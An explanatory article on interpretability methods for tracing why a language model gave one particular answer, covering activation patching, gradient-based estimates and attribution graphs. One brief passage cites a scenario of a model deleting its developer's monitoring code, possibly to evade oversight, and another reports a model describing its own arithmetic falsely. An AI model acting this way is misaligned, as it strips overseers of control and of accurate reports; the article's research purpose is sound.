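# Explaining one output of a language model: causes, contrasts and incident investigation

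## The question: why a false answer here and a true one there

Interpretability is AI research into how a neural network turns its input into its output. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, most of this research is about what a model tends to do across many prompts and which of its parts produce that behavior. But users usually want to know why the model gave one particular wrong answer, sometimes when it gave a right answer to almost the same question.

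In an invented example, a language model continues the prompt "The capital of Australia, home of the Opera House, is" with "Sydney" with probability 0.6. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is", that probability is 0.2. Otherwise the model answers "Canberra", which is the true capital. Someone runs each prompt once, gets "Sydney" from the longer one and "Canberra" from the shorter one, and asks why. The prompts are a near-identical pair, meaning that they differ slightly and one produced a false answer while the other produced a true one. The explanation must account for a single output, which is one answer that one model produced from one prompt on one occasion.

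### From prompt to token

Most current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps in this calculation.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If every word and comma counts as one token, the longer Australia prompt has twelve and the shorter one has five. Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token in training. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from them and adds it back. Researchers call the running total at each position in the prompt the residual stream.

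The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. On a twelve-token prompt, the running totals after each layer contain about 1.6 million numbers in all, and the parts inside each layer compute many more. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

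Each layer contains two kinds of components. One kind, attention heads, moves information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of the information it reads from them to the running total. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) mentions a well-studied case in which certain heads, given the sequence "ABABA", locate an earlier "A", pick up the token that followed it, and so help the model predict "B". In the Australia prompt, a head at the final word "is" could bring in information from "Australia", or from "Opera" and "House".

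An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of this as memory lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns and each match adds a stored vector to the total. On this interpretation, some MLP layer might respond to "capital" and "Australia" together and add a vector that favours "Canberra".

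After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The final position is the natural place for this, because heads never read from later positions and so only the last one has access to the whole prompt. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i, then

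P(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, and the draw is what the user sees.

Under this formula, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, called the logit difference. If each city name is a single token, the logit difference between "Sydney" and "Canberra" is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, for the longer prompt and ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, for the shorter one. The words about the Opera House therefore shifted the logit difference by about 1.8 in Sydney's favour. Much of the research on single outputs tries to find where in the network such a shift arises.

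Since every head and MLP layer adds to the same running total, the final logits are also a sum, and Ferrando and colleagues show how to split them into one contribution per component. This split is not a full explanation, because later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input. A head that adds almost nothing directly to the logit for "Sydney" may still affect it a great deal through later heads and MLP layers.

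### One event and the general claim

"Smoking causes cancer" is a claim about smokers in general, while "his smoking caused his cancer" is about one man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) calls the second kind of causation "singular", "token" or "actual" causation. ("Token" here is unrelated to the tokens of a language model.) An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion.

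A general causal claim can be true while a particular one is false. Smoking causes cancer, but asbestos may have caused a particular lifelong smoker's tumour. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a car crash that someone blames on faulty brakes rather than the heavy rain or the drunk driver. Faulty brakes, rain and drunk driving all cause accidents in general, but knowing that doesn't tell us which of them caused this one.

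An average effect may also describe nobody in the population. *From Type to Token* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza, 2026) defines the effect of a treatment on an individual q as Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome for q with the treatment minus the outcome without it. If a drug adds ten years to half its patients' lives and takes ten from the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes every patient's lifespan by ten years.

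In medicine, only one of the two terms can ever be observed, because nobody can rerun a smoker's last thirty years without the cigarettes. Language models are much easier to study, because anyone who has the weights can run the same model again without the Opera House phrase. In the invented example, the difference is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and it applies only to this prompt. This is a good start on an explanation, but removing the phrase takes out five words and two commas at once, and the subtraction cannot show which of them mattered or what the network did with them.

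*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking causal analysis. Backward-looking analysis starts from an effect that has already happened, as a question about "Sydney" does, and suits debugging after a failure. Forward-looking analysis describes how a system works in general and suits the design stage.

The invented model probably does confuse capitals with famous cities. This is a behaviour class, a kind of output that the model gives across many prompts: Sydney for Canberra, Istanbul for Ankara, Toronto for Ottawa. But the tendency can't explain to that person why the two answers differ, because it is present on both prompts in the pair, and the model still answered "Canberra" to the shorter one.

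Real measurements have the same limit. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the language model Minerva-7B on 125 prompts, which combined 25 facts with five ways of asserting a matching falsehood. The question and the request to correct any error stayed the same across the five. Minerva-7B answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly, but it correctly answered all 20 control prompts, which had true premises. Errors clustered where the wording took the falsehood for granted. This finding considerably narrows the class of prompts that produce errors, but it doesn't explain why the model answered wrongly about one fact and correctly about another under such a wording.

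Answers with the same label, true or false, don't necessarily share a mechanism either. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) sorted models' predictions into four groups: exact recall of a fact, reliance on a heuristic, guesswork, and generic language modelling. Two standard interpretability methods gave different results for each group. MLP layers in the middle of the network mattered most for exact recall, while late MLP layers at the last token were critical for heuristics and guesses. If different mechanisms can produce correct answers, there is little reason to assume that a single mechanism produces all the wrong capitals.

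Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, make the same complaint about interpretability research. Researchers have put much effort into circuits, subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out some skill, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Wu and Barez argue that a circuit for a skill does not explain why the model gave a particular answer to a particular query. In their example, a clinician asks an AI system whether a patient should have surgery and needs to know whether its recommendation rests on something irrelevant.

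### Three kinds of "why"

A single output can have several kinds of explanation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that trace an output to features of the input, to components inside the model, and to examples in the training data. If the output is "Sydney", an explanation based on the input might be that the prompt mentioned the Opera House. One based on the model's components might be that certain heads carried information from "Opera House" to the last position, where it raised the logit for "Sydney". One based on the training data might be that the model learned from text in which Australia appears with Sydney far more often than with Canberra.

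All of these could be true together, and a real pair of near-identical prompts shows how. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a small model, Pythia-410M, the capitals of made-up countries, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the facts tested, but "The capital of X:" for only 2.4% and the list-style "- Capital of X:" for none.

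Jang and colleagues then recovered the answers in three separate ways, each time starting from the list-style request that had failed. The table shows the share of capitals that the model produced exactly.

| What they changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: the request ends in "is" instead of a colon | 0.000 | 0.948 |
| Computation: the activations just before the answer come from a run on "The capital of X is" | 0.000 | 0.963 |
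| Training: the model had earlier seen other facts in five different phrasings | 0.000 | 0.977 |

The model failed because of the colon, because of the internal state the colon produced, and because its training had never prepared it for such requests. There is no point in arguing over which of these is the real cause until someone says what they can change. The result also rules out the possibility that the model had not learned the fact.

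This may not carry over to the Australia case, for two reasons. First, the model is small and its facts are artificial, and Jang and colleagues warn that facts learned from natural text may involve further mechanisms. Second, the effects they report are close to all-or-nothing. When a change raises accuracy from zero to 96%, the average result holds for nearly every case. With probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.2, the average is a much weaker guide to any single case.

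Training is often the deepest of the three answers, but it fits this question poorly. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes models trained on false facts about capitals. One Llama model gave the planted answer for 1 of 12 countries when the prompt asked only for the city, and for 11 of 12 when it asked for a factual sentence. Models without this training never gave it. The training was a cause of the false answers, but the prompt's wording determined whether they appeared. Both prompts in the Australia pair also ran on the same weights, so training explains why the model was vulnerable but not why its two answers differed. That difference comes from the prompt and the computation, which are the focus from here on.

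### Five approaches and what depends on them

Researchers have five main ways of explaining such an answer. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on the other and measures how much the output changes. Attribution graphs break the activations into features that people can interpret and map how these influence one another on a single prompt. Formal theories of actual causation state the conditions an event must meet to count as the cause of an outcome, although, as *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes, no single mathematical definition is generally accepted. Contrastive explanation holds that the question is always "why Sydney rather than some alternative?", and that the right answer depends on the alternative. Prompt experiments change only the wording of the prompt and observe how the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that such experiments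 are not "mechanistic" interpretability in the strict sense, which requires examining the model's internal representations.

The choice between explanations matters in practice because different causes need different repairs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe two failures from the spring of 2025. xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that come before the user's words. OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic after an update, and OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Correcting the system prompt fixes the Grok failure, but a similar correction would not undo the changes that training made to GPT-4o's weights.

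A wrong diagnosis matters more when the output is an action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model misread the task, perhaps by mistaking the code for a source of delay, then a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model was evading oversight on purpose, it will find a way around the filter, and the developer needs much stronger and more expensive safeguards.

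## The view that swapping activations finds the cause

Activation patching changes the model's computation directly, whereas rerunning the model without the Opera House phrase changes only the prompt. A researcher sets one component of the model to the state it had on another prompt, leaves the rest of the run alone, and lets the calculation finish. This is possible because anyone with the weights can read and overwrite any number the model computes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a neural network as a complete causal graph, meaning that the computation contains every step from the prompt to the output, with no hidden factors outside it.

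The result is also exact. For a given prompt and given weights, the logits are the same every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, because the model samples a token only after computing them. One run per swap is therefore enough, and the result is about this particular output, not similar outputs in general. If someone wants to know what inside the model made "Sydney" likely, it is hard to think of better evidence than changing something inside and seeing "Sydney" become less likely.

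### One swap, in both directions

In the Australia example, the longer prompt gives the false run and the shorter prompt gives the true run. The measure is the logit of "Sydney" minus the logit of "Canberra", which is 0.4 in the false run and −1.4 in the true run.

Both prompts begin with "The capital of Australia". Heads never read from later positions, so the activations at these four tokens are identical in the two runs and swapping them would change nothing. The words about the Opera House have no counterpart in the shorter prompt. That leaves the final "is", where whatever the model took from "Opera House" must arrive before it can affect the answer. (To swap activations at the other positions, a researcher would need a comparison prompt of the same length, and the choice of that prompt affects the result.)

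To test one attention head, the researcher runs the shorter prompt and saves the head's output at "is". The researcher then runs the longer prompt, replacing the head's output at "is" with the saved one. All later layers compute their updates from the altered running total, and the model produces new logits. Suppose the logit difference falls from 0.4 to −0.5. The effect of the swap is −0.9, half the size of the 1.8 gap between the two original runs. If the two cities share all the probability, "Sydney" drops from 0.6 to 0.38, and "Canberra" becomes the likelier answer.

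Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a swap as

I(n; x, x′) = L(M(x | do(n ← n(x′)))) − L(M(x)).

Here n is the component, x is the prompt whose run receives the swap, x′ is the prompt that supplies the activation, M is the model and L is the measure. The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that the researcher sets the value instead of letting the model compute it.

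The reverse experiment puts the head's output from the false run into the true run. Suppose the logit difference rises from −1.4 to −1.0, an effect of +0.4. The size of the effect can differ from the earlier −0.9 because the rest of the network is in a different state. For example, a later layer might favour "Sydney" only when two heads both supply a signal. Removing either signal from the false run would then remove the whole effect, while adding one of them to the true run would do nothing. An investigator should run both experiments because they test different things. As Kramár and colleagues put it, swapping into the run that shows the behaviour tests roughly whether an activation is necessary, and swapping out of it tests whether the activation is sufficient.

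A large enough swap always reproduces the other run's answer. If the researcher replaces the entire running total at "is" after the last layer, the false run gives exactly the true run's logits, because the logits depend only on that total. This result is certain in advance and explains nothing. Patching becomes informative when swapping a small component changes the answer a lot.

It is reasonable to worry that the patched run is artificial. It combines one head from the true run with everything else from the false run, which may never occur on any prompt, and later layers may respond to this combination in unusual ways. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* the argument that taking activations from a second prompt gives the component only values that it really produces on some input, whereas setting it to zero or adding noise may create values that it never produces. This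 argument applies only to the component's own values, not to their combination with the rest of the run.

### Estimating every swap at once

The main practical problem is the number of components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion places to swap an activation in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a 1,024-token prompt. They treat each neuron, a single number inside an MLP layer, as a separate component at each position. Each swap requires its own run, so testing them all at ten runs per second would take more than eight years. Even a twelve-token prompt would require about 32 million runs, which would take more than a month at the same rate.

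Neel Nanda, a co-author of that paper, had earlier proposed a shortcut called attribution patching. It replaces each experiment with an estimate from calculus. Let a be a component's activation in the run that receives the swap, let a′ be its activation in the other run, and let m(a) be the logit difference as a function of this activation alone. A Taylor expansion around a gives

m(a′) = m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇m(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + …

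The gradient ∇m(a) lists how steeply the logit difference rises or falls with each number in the activation. The matrix H describes how those slopes themselves change, and the remaining terms describe finer curvature. The exact effect of the swap is m(a′) − m(a). Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇m(a).

Suppose the head's output is two numbers. They change by 0.5 and −0.2 between the runs, and the slopes are −2 and 1. The estimate is 0.5 × (−2) + (−0.2) × 1 = −1.2. The exact swap gave −0.9, so the estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size.

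Backpropagation, which developers also use in training, computes the slope of the logit difference with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. Two ordinary forward passes supply a and a′, so three passes give an estimate for every component, whether there are a thousand or 2.7 billion.

The same calculation works for the connections between components, which researchers call edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced this version, called edge attribution patching (EAP). It scores every edge and keeps those with the largest absolute scores as a circuit. The same paper shows that the method fails completely with one popular measure, the KL divergence, which is the distance between the patched model's probabilities and the original ones. This distance is zero before any swap and can never be negative, so it starts at its minimum, where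 the slope is zero in every direction and every estimate is therefore zero. The logit difference doesn't have this problem.

### Flat slopes and cancelling effects

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a swap from a slope, which can be inaccurate when the swap is a large change. Suppose the measure is tanh(a), an S-shaped curve that levels off near −1 and 1, and the swap moves a from 3 to 0. The exact effect is tanh(0) − tanh(3) = −0.995. At a = 3 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.00987, so attribution patching estimates −3 × 0.00987 = −0.030 and misses 97% of the effect. If the swap instead moves a from 0 to 3, the starting slope is 1 and the estimate is +3, about three times the true effect of +0.995.

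Attention heads are especially prone to this failure, called saturation. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. If a head at "is" already gives 99% of its weight to "Opera", a slight change in its query barely affects the weights, but replacing the query entirely could still move the weight to "Australia". Kramár and colleagues compared each component's true rank with its estimated rank in Pythia-12B. They used a pair of prompts like the Australia pair, asking for the country of Barcelona in one and of Beijing in the other. The estimates ranked many queries and keys far too low.

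The other failure they identify is cancellation, which can happen when a component's direct effect on the logit difference and its indirect effect through later components have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +2.00 and the indirect effect is −1.90, the true total is +0.10. But if the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 5%, the estimate becomes 2.00 − 1.995 = 0.005, one-twentieth of the true total.

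AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, includes a fix for each failure. For saturation, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses slopes only from there on, which adds less compute than two forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example above, if the indirect effect runs through just one of 32 layers, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 2.00, and the final average is about 0.07, much closer to the true 0.10.

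Cancellation matters more for a single output than for a behaviour class. Kramár and colleagues found that it tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces it. They recommend the full AtP\* mainly for single pairs, and any such estimate only as a filter, followed by exact swaps for the highest-scoring components. The exact swaps can reveal that a component scored too high, but they miss components that scored too low to pass the filter.

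### Averaging slopes along the way

Another remedy is to measure the slope at several points between the two activations. In the tanh example, the slopes at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 0.786, 0.181 and 0.027. Their average is 0.331, and multiplying by −3 gives −0.994, almost exactly right. This is a three-step version of integrated gradients:

effect = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇m(a + t(a′ − a)) dt.

With enough steps, the answer is exact for a smooth measure, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. But each step takes a backward pass and each component needs its own path, so three passes are no longer enough.

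Two shortcuts reduce the computation needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The activations version gradually changes internal activations from one run's values to the other's. The inputs version gradually changes the token vectors at the start of the network, averages the resulting slopes at each component, and multiplies that average by the component's total change. It handles all components together, but Arora and colleagues point out that its formula ignores any uneven movement of the internal activations along the path. It therefore no longer guarantees the exact effect of a swap. When applied to edges, these methods are called EAP-IG.

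Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark to compare such methods. Each method ranks a model's edges on a task. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked edges, replaces the activations on the rest with those from a comparison prompt, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains. It repeats this for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the edges to the full model, and averages the distance from the full model's result. A score of 0 is perfect, and random rankings score about 0.7.

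The inputs version of EAP-IG did best on average. On the task of working out who receives a gift, it cut the score for the small model Qwen-2.5 from 0.15 (lower is better), with plain EAP, to 0.02. Exact patching of each edge scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that they used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. The second is that the effects of separate swaps may not predict what happens when many edges change together, so even perfect measurements of individual edges may not identify a good circuit.

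### Newer methods

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three passes of attribution patching but changes the backward one. Its method, relevance patching, treats certain nonlinear parts of the network as multipliers fixed at their values in this run. An analogous rule for tanh would replace the slope at 3 with the ratio tanh(3)/3, or 0.332. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives exactly the true effect, −0.995, but only because the swap ends at 0. If the swap ended at 1, the rule would give −0.66, while the true effect would be −0.23.

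The method often works very well. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared its estimates, and those of attribution patching, with exact patching over 100 prompts of the gift task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with the method. For attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching already reached 0.979, it fell slightly to 0.962. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, the correlation for MLP outputs rose less, from 0.471 to 0.622. Researchers must also choose suitable rules for each model design.

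Arora and colleagues ran relevance patching on the MIB tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table compares their scores with those from the original benchmark. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Gift task | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
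| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Relevance patching | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

On this model, neither the extra steps of integrated gradients nor the new backward rules improve the average over plain EAP. EAP-IG's advantage in the full benchmark comes from other models, so there is no single best method.

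These scores also describe circuits for whole tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive on some examples of a task and negative on others. The team discarded such edges and matched or beat EAP-IG in most of its tests. Discarding them is sensible for describing a task, but it could be a mistake in an investigation, because an edge that usually favours the right answer and occasionally opposes it may have caused the error. Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG produces less faithful circuits when it has only one prompt, and that more integration steps do not help.

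Two papers from 2026 study the error on individual swaps. One of them, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), adds back the second term of the Taylor expansion, the one with H. It shows that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the swap, not from curvature at the component. The size of the second term relative to the first serves as a warning score. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though most of the estimates it flagged were not that far off.

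In the tanh example, the warning score at a = 3 is about 3.0, well above the threshold. Adding the second term only changes the estimate from −0.030 to −0.118, because the curve is also nearly straight there. Splitting the swap into three steps and correcting each one gives −0.898. For the reverse swap, from 0 to 3, the curvature at the starting point is zero, so there is no warning even though the estimate is three times too large.

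In real models, Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. On the gift task in Llama 3.1, five corrected steps reduced this error from 19.8% to 3.5%. On factual questions, the kind that the Australia prompts ask, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. Those tests replaced a word with a random one, which probably disturbs the model more than a near-identical prompt would. Still, a ranking of heads on a factual question shouldn't rest on these estimates alone.

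*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) combines estimates with exact swaps. On a single prompt, the estimates for many neurons tend to err in the same direction. The method therefore performs exact swaps on a small representative sample, takes the median error, and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. It uses the remaining swaps on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 swaps per layer on Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to swap only the neurons with the largest estimates. The total error on factual prompts was then about 1.2% of the total effect. The gains held on a model with 32 billion parameters, where the swaps covered only 1% of the neurons in a layer.

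The contrast between 1.2% and 48.7% is smaller than it looks, because the two papers measure error differently and the lower figure includes exact measurements of the neurons that appeared most important. Kramár and colleagues also expect slope-based estimates to work better for small components, such as neurons, than for large ones. Corrections learned from other prompts were less dependable. On one model, they made the average effects for the gift task 52% less accurate.

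Someone investigating one false answer may not need these estimates for attention heads. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads, so swapping each one at the final "is" takes 1,024 runs, which is less than two minutes at ten runs per second. The estimates are needed for neurons, edges and long prompts, where it is sensible to use them to choose candidates and then perform the exact swaps.

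### Reading a high score

Suppose the exact swap confirms the head's effect of −0.9. This supports the claim that, in this run, replacing this head's output at "is" with its output from the shorter prompt lowers the logit difference between "Sydney" and "Canberra" by 0.9. As Zhang and colleagues note of their exact measurements, patching gives effects relative to the chosen intervention and measure. For example, a component that raised the logits of both cities by 2 would have no effect on the logit difference, even if it was the reason the model didn't answer "Melbourne". A low score is also ambiguous, since a backup component may have taken over.

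Separate scores don't establish a chain of causes. If an early head affects a later one, and the later one affects the answer, the early head may still not affect the answer. Mueller illustrates this with an example borrowed from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. In a network with many parallel routes, an early component can likewise change a later one without changing the output, so each claim about a chain needs its own test from end to end.

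The biggest limitation of swapping activations is that it can show which head affects the output without showing why. The head might carry the information that the Opera House is in Sydney, add support for famous cities whenever a prompt mentions a landmark, or respond to the extra clause between the commas. Any of these could produce the same −0.9, because the swap replaces everything the head carries at once.

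The researcher could separate these explanations with a different swap, by putting the head's output from "The capital of Turkey, home of the Hagia Sophia, is" into the false run about Australia. If the head carries the landmark's city, "Istanbul" should become more likely. If it only responds to the extra clause, the probability of "Sydney" should stay about the same. A hypothesis about what an activation represents is better supported when it correctly predicts which new answer a swap will produce.

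Mueller and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and give it its own half of the benchmark. One hypothesis they test is that part of an activation stores the digit to carry in addition. The sum 17 + 25 carries a one, while 30 + 47 does not. If the hypothesis is right, replacing that part of the activation for 17 + 25 with the same part from 30 + 47 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The predicted answer appeared in 65% of the tests with the best-known method for finding such parts, at the best layer of Llama 3.1. A similar test for the chosen letter in easy science questions reached 99%. Both rates cover only examples that the model had originally answered correctly, because they removed the rest.

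## The view that one answer can be traced through readable features

Activation patching leaves researchers to guess what information a component carries, and attribution graphs are meant to reduce that guesswork. They break the model's activations on one prompt into features, each of which responds to something a person can name, such as Texas or the beginning of an apology. They then map how these features influenced one another and the next token.

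If this view is right, someone asking about "Sydney" can get a very satisfying answer, a chain of named steps from the words of this prompt to this output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method works and evaluates it mainly on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

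### A readable stand-in

Some researchers build circuits from a model's own neurons, but neurons typically respond to many unrelated things. This may be because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept across several. To get more readable parts, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers.

Each feature in the transcoder reads the running total at one layer and adds to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Training pushes the transcoder to match the real MLP outputs with as few active features as possible, because rarely active features tend to stand for something specific. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average only 235 are active at each token.

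Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely, but the name can be wrong. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 possible sums, and found several mistakes in their own labels. One feature they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect labels to be much less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as subtly different kinds of refusal.

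The imitation is also far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with its transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50% of prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original model was more than 80% confident, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. They also excluded every prompt the model got wrong, and those are the prompts an investigator cares about. The 50% figure applies only to the 18-layer model, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Haiku's.

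A stand-in that often gives a different answer from the model can't explain the model's answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms equal to the real MLP outputs minus the transcoder's outputs. If a number in the real output is 5.0 and the transcoder produces 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The stand-in then reproduces the model's logits on that prompt exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, just as swapping the entire running total after the last layer guarantees its result, so the match is not evidence that the stand-in reaches the answer in the same way as the model.

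In the graph, error terms are nodes with arrows leading out but none leading in, and nobody can interpret them. Lindsey and colleagues reasonably defend them as a measure of how incomplete the explanation is, but sometimes nearly all of the explanation is missing. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had set off the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do worst on prompts unlike their training text, which may well include the prompts behind incidents.

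### From features to arrows

The MLP layers are not the only nonlinear part of a transformer. Attention weights depend on the prompt in a nonlinear way, and so does normalization, a step that rescales the vectors before each layer. The researchers freeze both at their values from the original run. Every direct effect of one feature on a later one is then linear, and the arrow between them has a simple size:

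arrow from s to t = a(s) × w(s→t).

Here a(s) is how active the source feature is on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target feature. The values of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the invented Australia example has a "say Sydney" feature at the final "is", with a threshold of 1. On the longer prompt, it receives 1.2 from features for the Opera House, 0.6 from features for Australia, −0.5 from features for capitals and 0.2 from an error node. The total is 1.5, so the feature is active. Without the Opera House arrow, the total would be 0.3 and the feature would be inactive. If the real graphs looked like this, they would explain why the two prompts get different answers and identify each contribution, which activation patching doesn't do by itself.

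Real graphs can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so software prunes them. It takes the absolute size of each arrow, scales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1, multiplies these shares along every path to the output, and adds the paths together. If A is the matrix of shares, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

In the example, the sizes of the four arrows add up to 2.5, so the Opera House features' share is 1.2/2.5, or 0.48. If "say Sydney" supplies half the input to the "Sydney" logit, the Opera House features have an influence of 0.24 through this path. The features for capitals have an influence of 0.10 through the same path, even though they opposed "Sydney". A high score means that a node mattered, but it doesn't show whether the node supported or opposed the output.

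The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so researchers group similar features by hand and treat each group as one step. Grouping is necessary because several features often have nearly the same function. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Someone comparing two prompts could find different "say Sydney" features on each and wrongly conclude that the mechanisms differ.

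Freezing attention is the more serious compromise. The graph shows what information heads moved between positions, but not why they read from those positions. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku correctly continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, which is that a head attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Older methods could explain this step, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

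The Australia pair could easily be one of these cases. If the extra clause made a head read from "House" instead of "Australia", the graph would contain a large arrow from the Opera House and a small one from Australia. It would not explain the size of either arrow, because it would omit the change in attention that made the difference.

### Testing the graph on the model

The graph describes the stand-in, which may compute the answer differently from the model. For example, suppose the model calculates its support for "Sydney" as 2x, where x is a signal from "Opera". If a signal y from "House" always had the same value as x in the training text, the transcoder could learn 2y instead and never make an error. The graph would then have an arrow from "House", although setting y to zero in the real model would not change its support for "Sydney". Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a perfect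 imitation could have this flaw, so they test each graph by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals.

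They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as the swap from the prompt about Turkey, and the result supports the Texas step in the graph.

Tracing can also show that a model's explanation of its own answer is false. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one. The graph instead showed two parallel calculations, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Asking a model why it answered "Sydney" is therefore a poor substitute for tracing how it produced that answer.

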